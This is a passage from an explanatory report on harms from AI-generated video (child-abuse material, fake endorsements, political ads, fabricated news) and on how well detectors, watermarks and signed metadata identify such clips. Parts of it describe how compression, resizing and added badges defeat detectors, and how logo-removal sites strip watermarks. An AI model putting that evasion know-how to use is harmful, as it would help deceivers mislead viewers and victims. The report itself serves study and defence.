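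The best figures on AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images and videos of such abuse online and works to have them removed. In January 2026 it reported that its analysts had found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. They placed about 65 per cent of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law.

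The charity's analysts assess each video themselves, so its figures are more reliable than a software estimate. But they cover only videos that were reported to the charity or that it found in its own searches. A few large collections could account for part of the 265-fold rise, although better searching alone seems unlikely to explain it. Some generated abuse material shows real children, including victims of earlier abuse, who suffer again when new footage of them circulates. Other material shows children who don't exist, so a generator can produce it without a photograph of any particular child.

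### False endorsement and fraud

Emily Schuman writes the American lifestyle blog Cupcakes and Cashmere and has more than 500,000 Instagram followers. Somebody turned a car selfie she had posted years earlier into a sponsored advertisement in which she held up a vial of a GLP-1 weight-loss drug for a telehealth company she had never heard of. Arielle Pardes reported the case in the Guardian on 12 September 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026). Another advertisement showed a version of Schuman with darker hair applying foundation for a cosmetics brand, and generated images on TikTok showed her promoting a blood-testing company.

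Schuman's followers noticed the drug advertisement before she did, because it seemed out of character for her. She and her manager reported it to Meta, but getting it removed took weeks of pressure. The cosmetics advertisement was still circulating when Pardes wrote. A lifestyle blogger is more likely to recommend foundation than a drug, so followers may have had less reason to question that advertisement.

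SmarterArticles points out that somebody expected enough profit to pay for advertising space, while Schuman was left to get the advertisement removed. It also put at risk her reputation, which creators rely on to attract advertisers. Michelle (2026), in *AI Is Put On Blast For Stealing Creators' Faces, Businesses Could Suffer*, likewise describes creators impersonated by scammers who fear losing income.

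Buyers also lose money to fake endorsements. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used in Celebrity Perfume Scam Mislead Consumers* (July 2025) records the use of fake videos and imitated voices to make celebrities, including the British influencer Molly-Mae Hague, seem to recommend perfumes. A 55-year-old buyer from Northamptonshire told Dazed that she was "gutted" to learn the videos were fake, and embarrassed to have believed them.

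The people who spread such videos may not have made them. Dazed found that other influencers had reposted most of the perfume clips or used a green screen to appear in front of them. TikTok's shop pays users for sales of products they recommend, even if they have few followers, so someone who reposts a convincing fake can profit from it.

Existing video, like a photograph, can be used as source material for a fake. In Talker News' *Doc claims AI account stole her face and voice* (2026), the doctor Lauren Wilkin says an account selling hair products took dozens of videos from her page and used AI to make her accent sound American. Changing her accent can leave her face, gestures and surroundings as the camera recorded them, so a viewer looking for visual errors may find none.

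Other sellers use people who do not exist. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes TikTok advertisements in which generated women wept while promoting weight-loss trackers, AI companions and "wellness" services. In *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares*, the consumer group Which? investigated apparent craftspeople who told sad stories. One account showed a young boy selling cardigans and, in other videos, a man selling inflatables. The website for the inflatables also sold the boy's cardigans.

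Videos of virtual personas can give buyers a false reason to trust a product, even though they use no real person's likeness. A vice president of the National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, said in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) that a virtual persona "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits". Its personal recommendation is therefore false even if the product works.

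False endorsements do not seem to have been counted as carefully as child-abuse videos. The OECD entry comes from a monitor that collects news articles and explains why each event counts as an incident. It shows which kinds of fraud occur, but a scam involving a celebrity is far more likely to appear in it than one involving an invented cardigan seller.

### Political deception

Spending on AI-generated political ads in the 2026 American midterms was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 elections, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Deck credits the figure to Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute.

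During the campaign, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks election advertising, counted ads made at least partly with AI. By May it had found 33, with about $20 million spent on them. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports 220 ads and more than $137 million by 11 October. In 2024 the project had found less than $50,000 in spending on such ads.

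The researchers looked for ads with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports and watched for generated pictures in the ads they already tracked. Project staff confirmed the ads that the researchers had flagged themselves, and the company AdImpact estimated the spending. The researchers call their total an undercount, because generated material is often hard to recognise and no federal rule requires a disclaimer.

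These sums measure what sponsors spent showing the ads, which has little to do with how much footage they generated. If a campaign spends $1 million showing an ad with two seconds of generated footage, the whole $1 million counts.

Republican sponsors accounted for 81 per cent of the ads and 88 per cent of the spending in October. Deck puts their share of ads at 90 per cent, but this is closer to the earlier spending figure and may refer to spending instead. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters tend to react more favourably to AI-generated ads, partly because their leaders support the technology.

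Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that only 27 per cent of the 220 ads carried a disclaimer, which is about 59 labelled ads and 161 unlabelled ones. The true share of unlabelled ads is probably higher, because a search for disclaimers finds labelled ads most easily. For example, if the researchers missed 100 unlabelled ads and no labelled ones, the unlabelled share would rise from 73 to 82 per cent.

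An unlabelled ad isn't necessarily deceptive, since some sponsors used generated video only to replace stock footage. Political strategists told The Express Tribune (2026) that generated video saves time and money and suits satire. The campaign's ads and parodies range from harmless to plainly deceptive.

| Example | What somebody generated | What a viewer could wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| A handshake in place of stock footage | The people and the setting | Very little, unless the ad presents it as a real meeting |
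| A labelled parody of Donald Trump as a baby | The whole performance | Very little |
| James Talarico reading out his own posts | His performance, but not the words | That he recorded himself reading them |
| Talarico giving a monologue on God and gender | His performance and the words | That he said these things |

Talarico was the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad with generated footage of him reading his posts, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The posts were real, so the ad misrepresented where the footage came from but did not invent his opinions. A generated voice and face could still make him seem angrier or more foolish than he was when he wrote the posts.

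The monologue came from an ad by Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, that also showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon. Viewers might take the crayon as a joke and still believe the speech. Talarico said his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race". Over several days, a separate group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six ads that used generated content to mock him. One showed him standing in the street with a sign reading "God is nonbinary" and calling Jesus "a radical feminist", according to PolitiFact.

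The Texas Tribune reported that Senator John Cornyn posted another unlabelled ad in January, showing his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog". Few viewers can have taken this literally. A study of deception would need to record what each ad led viewers to believe, which the share of ads with disclaimers does not measure.

Greenwood cites a poll by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 95 per cent of likely voters found it unacceptable to generate a video of an opponent saying something he never said. A smaller majority, 84 per cent, also rejected generating a voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate, even though that candidate could easily have agreed to it.

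A deceptive ad most directly harms the candidate it shows, who has to spend time correcting it. Voters may also stop trying to work out what is true. Ridout described the temptation to conclude, "I don't know what to believe anymore", which is the general distrust that Rini feared.

Spending figures also leave out videos that candidates post for free. Oregon's secretary of state is investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican primary for Congress, broke a state disclosure law with videos on social media, according to OPB (2026). A clip targeting the councillor would cost nothing to post in a neighbourhood group and would not appear in any advertising database.

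### Invented news footage

On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran. A grainy black-and-white clip that looked like security camera footage showed an explosion at the prison gate. Israel's foreign minister shared it, and several news organisations used it. Fact-checkers then noticed that it closely matched an old photograph of the gate, which somebody had very probably animated. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later linked the clip's early spread to a network of fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

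The attack was real, so viewers who concluded that Israel had bombed the prison were right, but the clip misrepresented how it happened. It showed a neat explosion at a gate, whereas Iranian officials said the attack killed dozens of people. The dead and their families had an interest in an accurate record, and so did the news organisations that used the clip and then had to withdraw it.

BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that the three most viewed fake videos of that month's war between Israel and Iran had more than 100 million views combined. That figure covers only fakes that someone detected. It also doesn't show how many people saw the videos, since one person can watch a clip several times, and some viewers may have watched because they had heard the video was fake.

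People also fabricate footage of disasters. When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, AFP's fact-checkers identified dozens of fabricated videos of the storm, many with OpenAI's Sora watermark. Text prompts were probably enough to make the Sora clips, because Sora did not accept existing video at the time and generating a flooded street or a broken roof doesn't require a photograph of a particular person. Such clips can mislead people deciding whether to leave home, and they make it harder for residents to get attention for genuine footage.

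Some fabricators change as little as possible. In *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes accounts on X that alter real photographs of celebrities to fit invented gossip. The results can convince people because most of the original picture remains. One account posted a photograph of the actress Lena Dunham with the singer Miley Cyrus's face added and asked how Cyrus's body had changed so quickly. The motive appears to be money, because X can pay verified accounts whose posts spread widely.

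A reverse-image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, exposed the Dunham photograph. The same search may find the source of a video's first frame, if that source is public. It would be little help with a storm clip generated from a prompt, because there is no original to find.

### What the counts leave out

The available figures count pictures for Grok, videos for child abuse, dollars for political advertising and views for the war, so nobody can add them together or use them to say which kind of misuse is most common. They also depend on somebody recognising a fake, so a count can fall while misuse grows. Suppose people make 1,000 deceptive clips in one year and investigators recognise 60 per cent of them. The next year people make 2,000, but the clips are more realistic and investigators recognise only 25 per cent. The count falls from 600 to 500, although the number of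 fakes has doubled.

Private cases are especially easy to miss. If a man makes a sexual clip of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop, the case will probably never appear in statistics, and she may never know. If he sends it to a few friends, they may have good reasons not to report him. Schuman had half a million followers to warn her about the advertisement, but most people have nobody watching for misuse of their face.

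### How far misuse depends on references

Judging by the cases, generators seem dangerous to private people because they accept reference material, which lets a user target someone whose face the model has never learned. The cases don't support the same explanation for misuse in general.

| Case | Likely input | Would text alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Women undressed by Grok | A photograph of each woman | No, for anyone who is not famous |
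| Schuman's drug advertisement | Her selfie | Probably not |
| Wilkin's hair-product videos | Her own videos | No |
| Talarico's monologue | Probably photographs or footage of him | Only if the model had learned his face |
| Weeping women and cardigan sellers | Probably text, or pictures of invented people | Yes |
| Explosion at the prison gate | Probably an old photograph | Yes for an explosion, but not for that gate |
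| Storm footage | Probably text | Yes |

Investigators rarely see the original request, so several of these inputs are guesses based on the finished footage. A seller could have based an invented woman on a stranger's photograph, which would make the stranger a victim.

The kind of input is a better guide to who a clip harms than to how much harm it does. People whose photographs or videos are used as input are wronged even if nobody believes the result, as the Grok affair showed. If the user only describes an invented seller or a flooded street, the clip mostly harms viewers, and only if they believe it. A strict check on uploaded faces could have protected Schuman, but it would have let most of the storm footage through.

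Reported cases probably exaggerate how much misuse depends on reference images or video of real people. A woman who finds her face in an advertisement has a reason to complain and can prove that she never made it. If the advertisement instead shows an invented person selling a cardigan, no real person has been depicted who could complain, and the buyer may only think that the cardigan was poor.

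## Detecting generated video by machine

Face checks on uploads miss clips that people make from text alone or on their own computers. A detector can check both kinds because it examines the finished clip. A platform could run one on everything people post, and the councillor could run one on a video a neighbour forwarded to her. But most detectors that researchers tested in 2026 performed badly on footage from leading generators, and the results depended partly on whether the generator started from text, an image or a video.

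### Three families of detector

The oldest family of detectors, which researchers call traditional, consists of classifiers trained on clips labelled real or generated. They measure traces of generation in the pixels or the motion. Some score a few frames separately and average the results, while others measure how the picture changes from one frame to the next.

*SpecSem-Net* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) describes a classifier that uses fine detail, where generators tend to leave faint, regular patterns. It converts each frame into frequencies, removes the low ones, which hold broad shapes and colours, and turns the rest back into a picture. Hair and leaves also produce a lot of fine detail, so a second network processes the ordinary frame, and its output adjusts how strongly the classifier weighs different features of the detail. A transformer then combines the frames into one verdict.

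Video processing can destroy such traces. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that compression, motion blur and resizing remove much of the fine detail that still-image detectors depend on. One such detector, NPR, averaged 80.3 per cent accuracy on four sets of images but 51.7 per cent on four sets of videos, where guessing would give about 50.

A second approach uses a general multimodal model, such as Gemini or GPT, that accepts both images and text. The tester gives it some frames and asks whether the clip is real. The model is not trained specifically for this task, but it has learned much about how the world looks, so it may detect a cup passing through a table. It can also generate an explanation for its answer, though the explanation may be wrong.

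Developers can also fine-tune a multimodal model on clips labelled as real or generated. Skyra and BusterX++ are detectors built this way. The aim is to combine a general model's knowledge with a classifier's training on generated footage.

### How researchers score a detector

Most classifiers give each clip a score, and the user picks a threshold above which to flag it as generated. Three common measures depend on that threshold:

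fake recall = generated clips flagged / all generated clips

false-positive rate = real clips flagged / all real clips

balanced accuracy = (fake recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

A detector that flags every video has 100 per cent recall on fakes, but its false-positive rate is also 100 per cent, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as a detector that flags nothing.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated clip a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. It does not depend on a threshold. Suppose three generated clips score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three real clips score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The generated clip has the higher score in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 67 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two of the generated clips and one of the real ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 67 per cent.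 Raising the threshold to 0.65 lowers the balanced accuracy to 50 per cent but leaves the AUC unchanged.

Random scores give an AUC of 50 per cent. A lower AUC means that the detector usually rates a real clip as more likely to be generated than a clip that actually is. Reversing every score would raise an AUC of 30 per cent to 70, so the scores do contain information. This is little help in practice, because a user would have to know beforehand that the scores need reversing for a particular generator's clips.

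### Real crises with invented continuations

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested all three families on footage that could cause public harm. In August they released RA-Bench, a benchmark built from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, political events and similar subjects. Gemini wrote a description of each clip, leaving out names, and the researchers gave this description and the clip's first frame to nine generators, four open and five commercial. The resident made the petition clip in the same way.

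The generators produced 16,056 clips. Some commercial services refused requests on safety grounds, and Seedance 2.0 refused the most, 306 of the 1,830. The researchers removed the sound and saved real and generated clips in the same compression format so that detectors could not tell them apart by file type.

Seven traditional detectors had published AUCs of 67.6 to 98.6 per cent. On RA-Bench, their average AUC ranged from 43.9 per cent on Runway's clips to 57.3 per cent on those from LTX, an open model. Of the 63 combinations of detector and generator, 26 gave an AUC below 50 per cent. The published results were also a poor guide to choosing a detector. UnivFD, for example, dropped from second to sixth among the six detectors that earlier researchers had tested on the same clips.

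Some of the drop may come from how the detectors were trained rather than from harder clips. Six of the published figures come from a benchmark whose makers trained the detectors on a recent video generator, whereas Liang and colleagues used the versions released by the detectors' developers. Still, a platform that downloads a detector gets the released version, so the lower figures are closer to what it could expect.

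The general multimodal models did somewhat better, but not reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best of ten, with a balanced accuracy of 63.4 per cent when asked for a simple verdict. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled more than 99 per cent of the real clips but only 2.9 to 4.4 per cent of the generated ones. When it was also asked to rate each clip from 0 to 100, its ratings had an AUC of 62.1 per cent. The ratings therefore reflected some differences between real and generated clips, even though GPT-5.5 labelled nearly all of them real.

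Small changes in the question could reverse a model's answers. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series flagged 19.7 per cent of generated clips when asked only for a verdict, and 97.8 per cent when asked to assess five aspects of the clip first. The researchers tested the commercial models in June and July, so newer ones may do better.

Skyra seemed to be the strongest of the fine-tuned detectors, with a balanced accuracy of about 69 per cent, but part of its success came from the clips' length. Its standard prompt gives the time of each frame. One version of Skyra flagged 33.8 per cent of Wan 2.2's clips when their lengths varied, and 96.4 per cent when the researchers had the model make every clip about five seconds long. When the researchers replaced the times with frame numbers and kept the pictures the same, Skyra's balanced accuracy on RA-Bench fell to between 54 and 55 per cent.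 In its training data, a final time of exactly five seconds was associated with one of the two labels, so Skyra had probably learned to use the times.

BusterX++ classified nearly every clip as real and detected only 4.1 to 9.1 per cent of the generated ones, depending on the generator.

### People and machines on the same clips

Twenty reviewers also judged the RA-Bench videos without knowing where each came from, and could answer "real", "generated" or "uncertain". They identified 68.6 per cent of the videos from open models as generated, but only 52.9 per cent of those from commercial models. The table compares the reviewers with the best general model and the average of the traditional detectors.

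| Generator | Reviewers' fake recall (%) | Gemini's balanced accuracy (%) | Traditional detectors' mean AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniWeaving (open) | 75.8 | 66.6 | 56.1 |
| Wan 2.2 (open) | 67.5 | 63.4 | 50.9 |
| Wan 2.2 Lightning (open) | 66.6 | 61.6 | 54.2 |
| LTX (open) | 64.6 | 74.5 | 57.3 |
| Hailuo | 63.0 | 59.9 | 54.0 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 43.9 |
| HappyHorse | 55.9 | 62.5 | 49.1 |
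| Kling 3 | 45.1 | 60.1 | 48.8 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.3 | 47.5 |

The result for Gen-4.5 is close to the 56.1 per cent in Runway's own study, although the clips showed very different subjects. Reviewers also labelled 22.8 per cent of the real crisis clips they reviewed as generated. With "uncertain" counted as wrong, their balanced accuracy was about 66 per cent, slightly above Gemini's. Clips from Seedance 2.0 were the hardest for both to detect.

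To test whether machines catch the clips that fool people, the researchers collected 633 generated clips that all five assigned reviewers had called real. About half came from Kling or Seedance. Gemini flagged 34.3 per cent of these clips, compared with 49.9 per cent of a set with the same mix of generators. The traditional detectors' performance barely changed, with an average AUC of 47.5 per cent, but their accuracy was already low.

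### More real frames, fewer clips caught

An experiment in RA-Bench bears directly on whether the kind of input matters. Liang and colleagues gave the same 1,830 prompts to one generator, Wan 2.2, under three conditions. It received either the prompt alone, the prompt with the real clip's first frame, or the prompt with the clip's first and last frames.

| Measure | Prompt only | First frame | First and last frames |
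|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models: average fake recall | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.3% |
| Traditional detectors: average AUC | 33.4% | 50.9% | 44.6% |
| Traditional detectors: average distance of AUC from 50% | 24.1 points | 9.9 points | 10.6 points |

The average for the fine-tuned models covers five cases: two versions of Skyra, each tested with times and with frame numbers, and BusterX++. In all five, fake recall fell each time the generator received another real frame. The false-positive rate did not change because the real clips were the same throughout.

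The traditional detectors did not become useful when the generator received a first frame, although their average AUC rose from 33.4 to 50.9 per cent. An AUC of 33.4 per cent means they tended to rank generated clips as more real than genuine ones, and 50.9 per cent is close to guessing.

The last row of the table, calculated from the seven detectors' separate results, shows how far they were from guessing in either direction. On this measure, the traditional detectors also separated prompt-only clips from real footage most clearly, though they usually rated the real footage as more likely to be generated. CNNSpot's AUC was 15.9 per cent for prompt-only clips and 35.5 per cent for clips made with a first frame. Reversing its scores would change the 15.9 per cent to 84.1. Reversal is not dependable, though. D3's AUC was 20.2 per cent for prompt-only clips, 55.4 with a first frame and 29.8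 with two frames, so a user would need to know how a clip was made before deciding how to interpret its score.

A likely explanation is that a real frame gives the generator the lighting, grain and clutter of an actual recording, which it carries into the invented frames. The team also found support for this in clips from the same generator, where those that stayed closer to the supplied picture were harder for Gemini to catch. Its fake recall was 14.4 percentage points lower at the upper quartile of closeness than at the lower quartile. Clips with a lot of movement were somewhat easier to catch.

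The experiment used only Wan 2.2, so the size of the effect may differ for Seedance or Kling. It also did not test pictures used as references for a person's appearance. The resident's car-park clip contains the councillor's face but no real frame, so these results don't show whether detectors would treat it more like a prompt-only clip or one with a first frame.

### Clips made from existing video

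An edited recording should be even harder to detect, because most of what it shows came from a camera. Ma, Xue and colleagues included edited recordings in AIGVDBench, which has more than 440,000 videos and 31 sources of generated footage (*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, 2026). They trained most of their 33 detectors on clips from a single generator, Open-Sora, and tested them on clips from the other sources.

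All ten of the frame-by-frame classifiers had their lowest average AUC on video-to-video clips. CNNSpot, for example, scored 89.6 per cent on image-to-video, 84.8 on text-to-video and 78.6 on video-to-video. Four of the detectors that analyse motion were exceptions in Ma and colleagues' results, although they write that video-to-video was hardest for every detector. One of the four, SlowFast, scored 78.2 per cent on video-to-video and 72.3 on image-to-video.

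These averages also appear to contradict RA-Bench, since most of the frame-by-frame classifiers did better on image-to-video than on text-to-video. This is probably because each category contained different generators. The image-to-video group included some from 2023, such as Stable Video Diffusion, which are easy to detect. Comparing clips from one family of models is fairer, and LTX was the only family the team tested in all three modes.

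| Detector | Text-to-video AUC (%) | Image-to-video AUC (%) | Video-to-video AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 96.8 | 81.4 | 71.8 |
| Gram-Net | 93.0 | 71.6 | 59.6 |
| UnivFD | 94.7 | 89.9 | 89.4 |
| ForgeLens | 95.6 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| DeCoF | 87.7 | 81.5 | 81.3 |

Nine of the ten frame-by-frame classifiers follow this order, as do Skyra and BusterX++. The video-to-video clips came from a slightly newer version of LTX, which could explain part of the last drop. The benchmark includes video-to-video clips from only two generators and excludes face swaps.

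A single verdict may not be much use for edited footage. In the clip with the banknotes, the money was generated but the room was not, so the councillor would need a detector that marks the altered part of the picture.

### What happens after a clip is shared

People rarely receive a clip as the generator saved it. A messaging service may compress it, someone may record it from a screen, or an account may add a logo. Liang and colleagues imitated these changes with 150 of the real clips and their generated counterparts. They recompressed each video, halved its width and height, reduced it to eight frames a second and added an invented news badge.

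Before these changes, the fine-tuned models flagged 46.0 per cent of the generated clips on average. Compression alone reduced this to 29.9 per cent, and all four changes together reduced it to 1.4 per cent. Adding only the news badge to the compressed clips reduced it from 29.9 to 14.0 per cent, although the badge is not evidence of where the footage came from. The models also became more likely to label genuine clips as real, so the badge biased them towards answering "real" without helping them tell real clips from fake ones.

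The traditional detectors' average AUC fell from 51.4 to 47.3 per cent. ForgeLens dropped much further, from 61.6 to 35.6 per cent, while D3 rose from 49.3 to 54.1 per cent.

This was a simulation, and real platforms may process clips less harshly. Eight frames a second, for example, is unusually low. But halving the size of a compressed clip was enough to cut the share of fakes that the fine-tuned models caught to 7.9 per cent, and a video forwarded several times could easily be compressed and shrunk that much.

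### Detectors that report better results

Several newer detectors have scored much higher on generators that were not in their training data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) make the best case for them in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, arguing that detectors fail on new generators because they learn to recognise the ones they were trained on. They took an ordinary detector trained on ten generators and used its internal numbers to guess which generator had made a clip. With only five example clips from each generator, they guessed correctly 73.9 per cent of the time.

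Their system, FORGE, discourages this during training.

1. It measures how much each token of a clip contributes to identifying the generator, and how much it contributes to telling real from fake.
2. It selects the tenth of the tokens that matter most for the generator and relatively little for the verdict.
3. It alters those tokens in the direction that most confuses the identification of the generator.
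4. It trains the detector to give the same correct verdict with and without the alteration.

After this training, guesses about which generator made a clip were right only 43.4 per cent of the time. When the team altered tokens according to the generator alone, ignoring the real-or-fake verdict, the detector did slightly worse than with ordinary training. Some traces that identify a generator are apparently also good evidence that a clip is fake.

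FORGE averaged 93.9 per cent accuracy on 29 sets of clips that it had not trained on. Some sets came from generators related to those in its training data, but its accuracy was still 91.9 per cent on the 18 sets from unrelated generators. It scored 95.2 per cent on clips from Google's Veo 3 and 75.2 per cent on clips from Sora 2.

The conditions were easier than RA-Bench's in some respects. The real videos came from a separate collection and were not matched to the fakes, so a detector could benefit from differences in subject or filming style. In RA-Bench, each fake opens with the same frame as a real clip. Zhou and colleagues tested compression, and on five sets of clips the AUC was still 87.7 per cent at the strongest setting. They did not combine compression with a smaller picture, fewer frames and a news badge.

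Other new detectors give similar results, with similar reservations. Zhang and Wan trained theirs on output from three open models. It was 87.3 per cent accurate on five commercial generators that were not used in training, and its lowest score was 79.3 per cent, on Sora. Half the generated test clips were the companies' own demonstrations, which probably looked more polished than the real videos of everyday actions. The detector in *Video as Natural Augmentation*, trained on both still images and video frames, averaged 90.4 per cent across four sets of videos but scored only 77.1 per cent on one of them.

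High scores also depend on which generators a test includes. Many papers use the GenVideo collection, on which the last two detectors scored above 95 per cent. According to *TUE-Detector* (2026), the standard test trains a detector on videos from ten generators and tests it on videos from ten others. That design is sensible, but the second ten include older generators such as Runway's Gen-2, from 2023, and the first version of Sora.

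A detector's score also depends on whether the test clips were generated from text, images or existing video. In AIGVDBench, the classifier Effort had an average AUC of 94.1 per cent on clips from 11 mostly commercial sources, far above most of its rivals. Ma and colleagues attribute this largely to the fact that most of those clips were text-to-video. On the benchmark's video-to-video clips, Effort's AUC was 74.7 per cent. A company could therefore quote an excellent result for a detector that would often miss video-to-video fakes such as the councillor's banknotes.

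*CoCoVideo* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses harder material, with fakes that come from 13 commercial generators and share a first frame with a real clip. Its detector combines two of the families. A classifier decides the clear cases, and a multimodal model examines the uncertain ones. In one example, the classifier rated a clip as more likely real, but the multimodal model detected that a suspension bridge had turned into a chimney.

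The combined system was 90.7 per cent accurate on new clips from the 13 generators in its training data. On five other collections, accuracy ranged from 57.0 to 74.6 per cent. On GenVideo, it correctly accepted 84.8 per cent of the real clips but caught only 23.6 per cent of the fakes. Feng and colleagues blame the very short clips in that collection, which their program had to lengthen by repeating the last frame. They may be right, but a detector on a public platform would have to handle clips of every length.

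The evidence supports Zhou and colleagues' claim that better training helps detectors identify video from new generators. It does not yet show that the improvement holds with matched real footage, video editing and several rounds of sharing all at once. Running FORGE on RA-Bench would be a good test of this.

### When most footage is real

Even a good detector produces many false alarms if generated clips are rare. Suppose people post a million clips on a platform, of which 10,000 are generated and 990,000 are real. On RA-Bench's commercial generators, the traditional detectors caught an average of 4.4 per cent of fakes at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. At those rates, they would catch 440 generated clips and wrongly flag 49,500 real ones.

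The chance that a flagged clip is generated follows from Bayes' rule:

P(generated | flagged) = r·p / [r·p + f·(1 − p)]

where p is the share of clips that are generated, r is the fake recall and f is the false-positive rate. Here the answer is 440 out of 49,940, or 0.9 per cent. That is slightly less than the 1 per cent chance for a clip picked at random, so the platform would do marginally better by flagging clips with a lottery.

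The same calculation, applied to FORGE's published scores on Sora 2, implies that the detector identified about 52 per cent of the generated clips and wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the real ones, if the test had equal numbers of each.

| Detector | Fake recall | False-positive rate | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged | Share of flagged clips that are generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional average, commercial generators | 4.4% | 5% | 440 | 49,500 | 0.9% |
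| RA-Bench's reviewers, commercial generators | 52.9% | 22.8% | 5,290 | 225,720 | 2.3% |
| FORGE on Sora 2 | 52% | 2% | 5,200 | 19,800 | 21% |
| Hypothetical detector | 90% | 0.5% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |

FORGE would be a great improvement, but about four in five of its alarms would still be false. A platform could use it to pick clips for a person to review, but automatically removing or labelling all 25,000 flagged clips would wrong thousands of people who had posted genuine footage. Lowering the false-positive rate matters more than catching a few more fakes, because there are 99 real clips for every generated one.

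A single disputed clip is different, because people already have a reason to suspect it. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is an even chance that the petition clip is generated, and a detector performs as FORGE did on Sora 2. If the detector flags the clip, the probability rises to 96 per cent, so the flag is strong evidence for the councillor. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 33 per cent, because the detector misses nearly half of fakes.

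The resident could still post the second result as proof that the clip is real, but it would be even weaker evidence if the clip had already passed through several phones. Based on the fine-tuned models' results after simulated sharing, a clip that passes the test is about as likely to be fake as it was before the test.

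## Watermarks, signed metadata and labelling laws

The company that runs a video generator knows which clips it made and can mark them before release, whereas a detector has to infer a clip's origin from the pictures. A visible watermark is a logo or caption in the picture. A hidden watermark is a faint pattern that viewers don't notice but a program can read. Signed metadata is a record stored in the file beside the footage, with a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes. The company can also leave the clip unmarked and keep a fingerprint of it, a compact description of its pictures or sound, in a database for later comparison.

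| Method | After re-encoding | After cropping | After screen recording | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | Remains | Remains unless the crop cuts it off | Remains | Any viewer |
| Hidden watermark | Usually readable, if the designers prepared for it | Often readable | Sometimes readable | Anyone with access to the right reader |
| Signed metadata | Lost or invalid, unless the software writes a new record | Lost or invalid, unless the software writes a new record | Lost | Anyone with free software |
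| Fingerprint | Usually matches | Matches if enough of the picture remains | Often matches | Whoever can search the database |

OpenAI marked each Sora 2 clip with a moving logo of a small cloud with cartoon eyes and put signed metadata in the clip's file. It also maintained search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora from its images or sound.

404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found about half a dozen websites offering to remove the logo. Its reporters tried three, and each removed it within seconds. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at Berkeley, told 404 Media that this was "predictable", because the same thing had happened to earlier generators. Slashdot reposted the story on 7 October 2025, a week after Sora 2's launch.

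The logo still had some value. Three weeks later, many of the fabricated videos of Hurricane Melissa showed it, so many people who spread false footage apparently don't take even a few seconds to hide where it came from. But anyone can also paste a copy of the logo onto a genuine clip to discredit it, so the presence or absence of a visible watermark is only weak evidence of whether a clip is real.

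### How a program hides and reads a watermark

*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's hidden watermark for pictures. One network, the encoder, adds the mark to a finished picture, and another, the decoder, reads it. The method works with any generator, because it doesn't depend on how the picture was made. Applied to video, a system of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The service chooses a message, such as a string of 48 ones and zeros.
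2. The encoder takes a frame and the message, and calculates a tiny change to each pixel. The service adds these changes to the frame.
3. The service repeats this for every frame, so that a short excerpt still contains the message.
4. To check a clip, the decoder estimates each of the 48 bits in each frame. The program averages the estimates across frames and rounds them to ones and zeros.
5. The program compares the result with the service's message and reports a watermark if enough bits agree.

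Developers train the encoder and decoder together, deliberately damaging the frames between encoding and decoding, for example by compressing, shrinking or cropping them. The encoder learns to put the message where ordinary processing is unlikely to destroy it. A penalty for visible changes keeps the message faint.

The program can't require all 48 bits to match, because processing usually flips a few. Suppose it requires 40. An unmarked clip gives bits that agree with the message by luck, like 48 coin tosses, so the chance that it passes is

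P(40 or more) = [C(48,40) + C(48,41) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ = 465,174,935 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.0000017

or about 1.7 in a million. A platform that checked 990,000 real clips would expect one or two false alarms. At the error rate implied by its Sora 2 scores, the detector FORGE would wrongly flag 19,800 of them.

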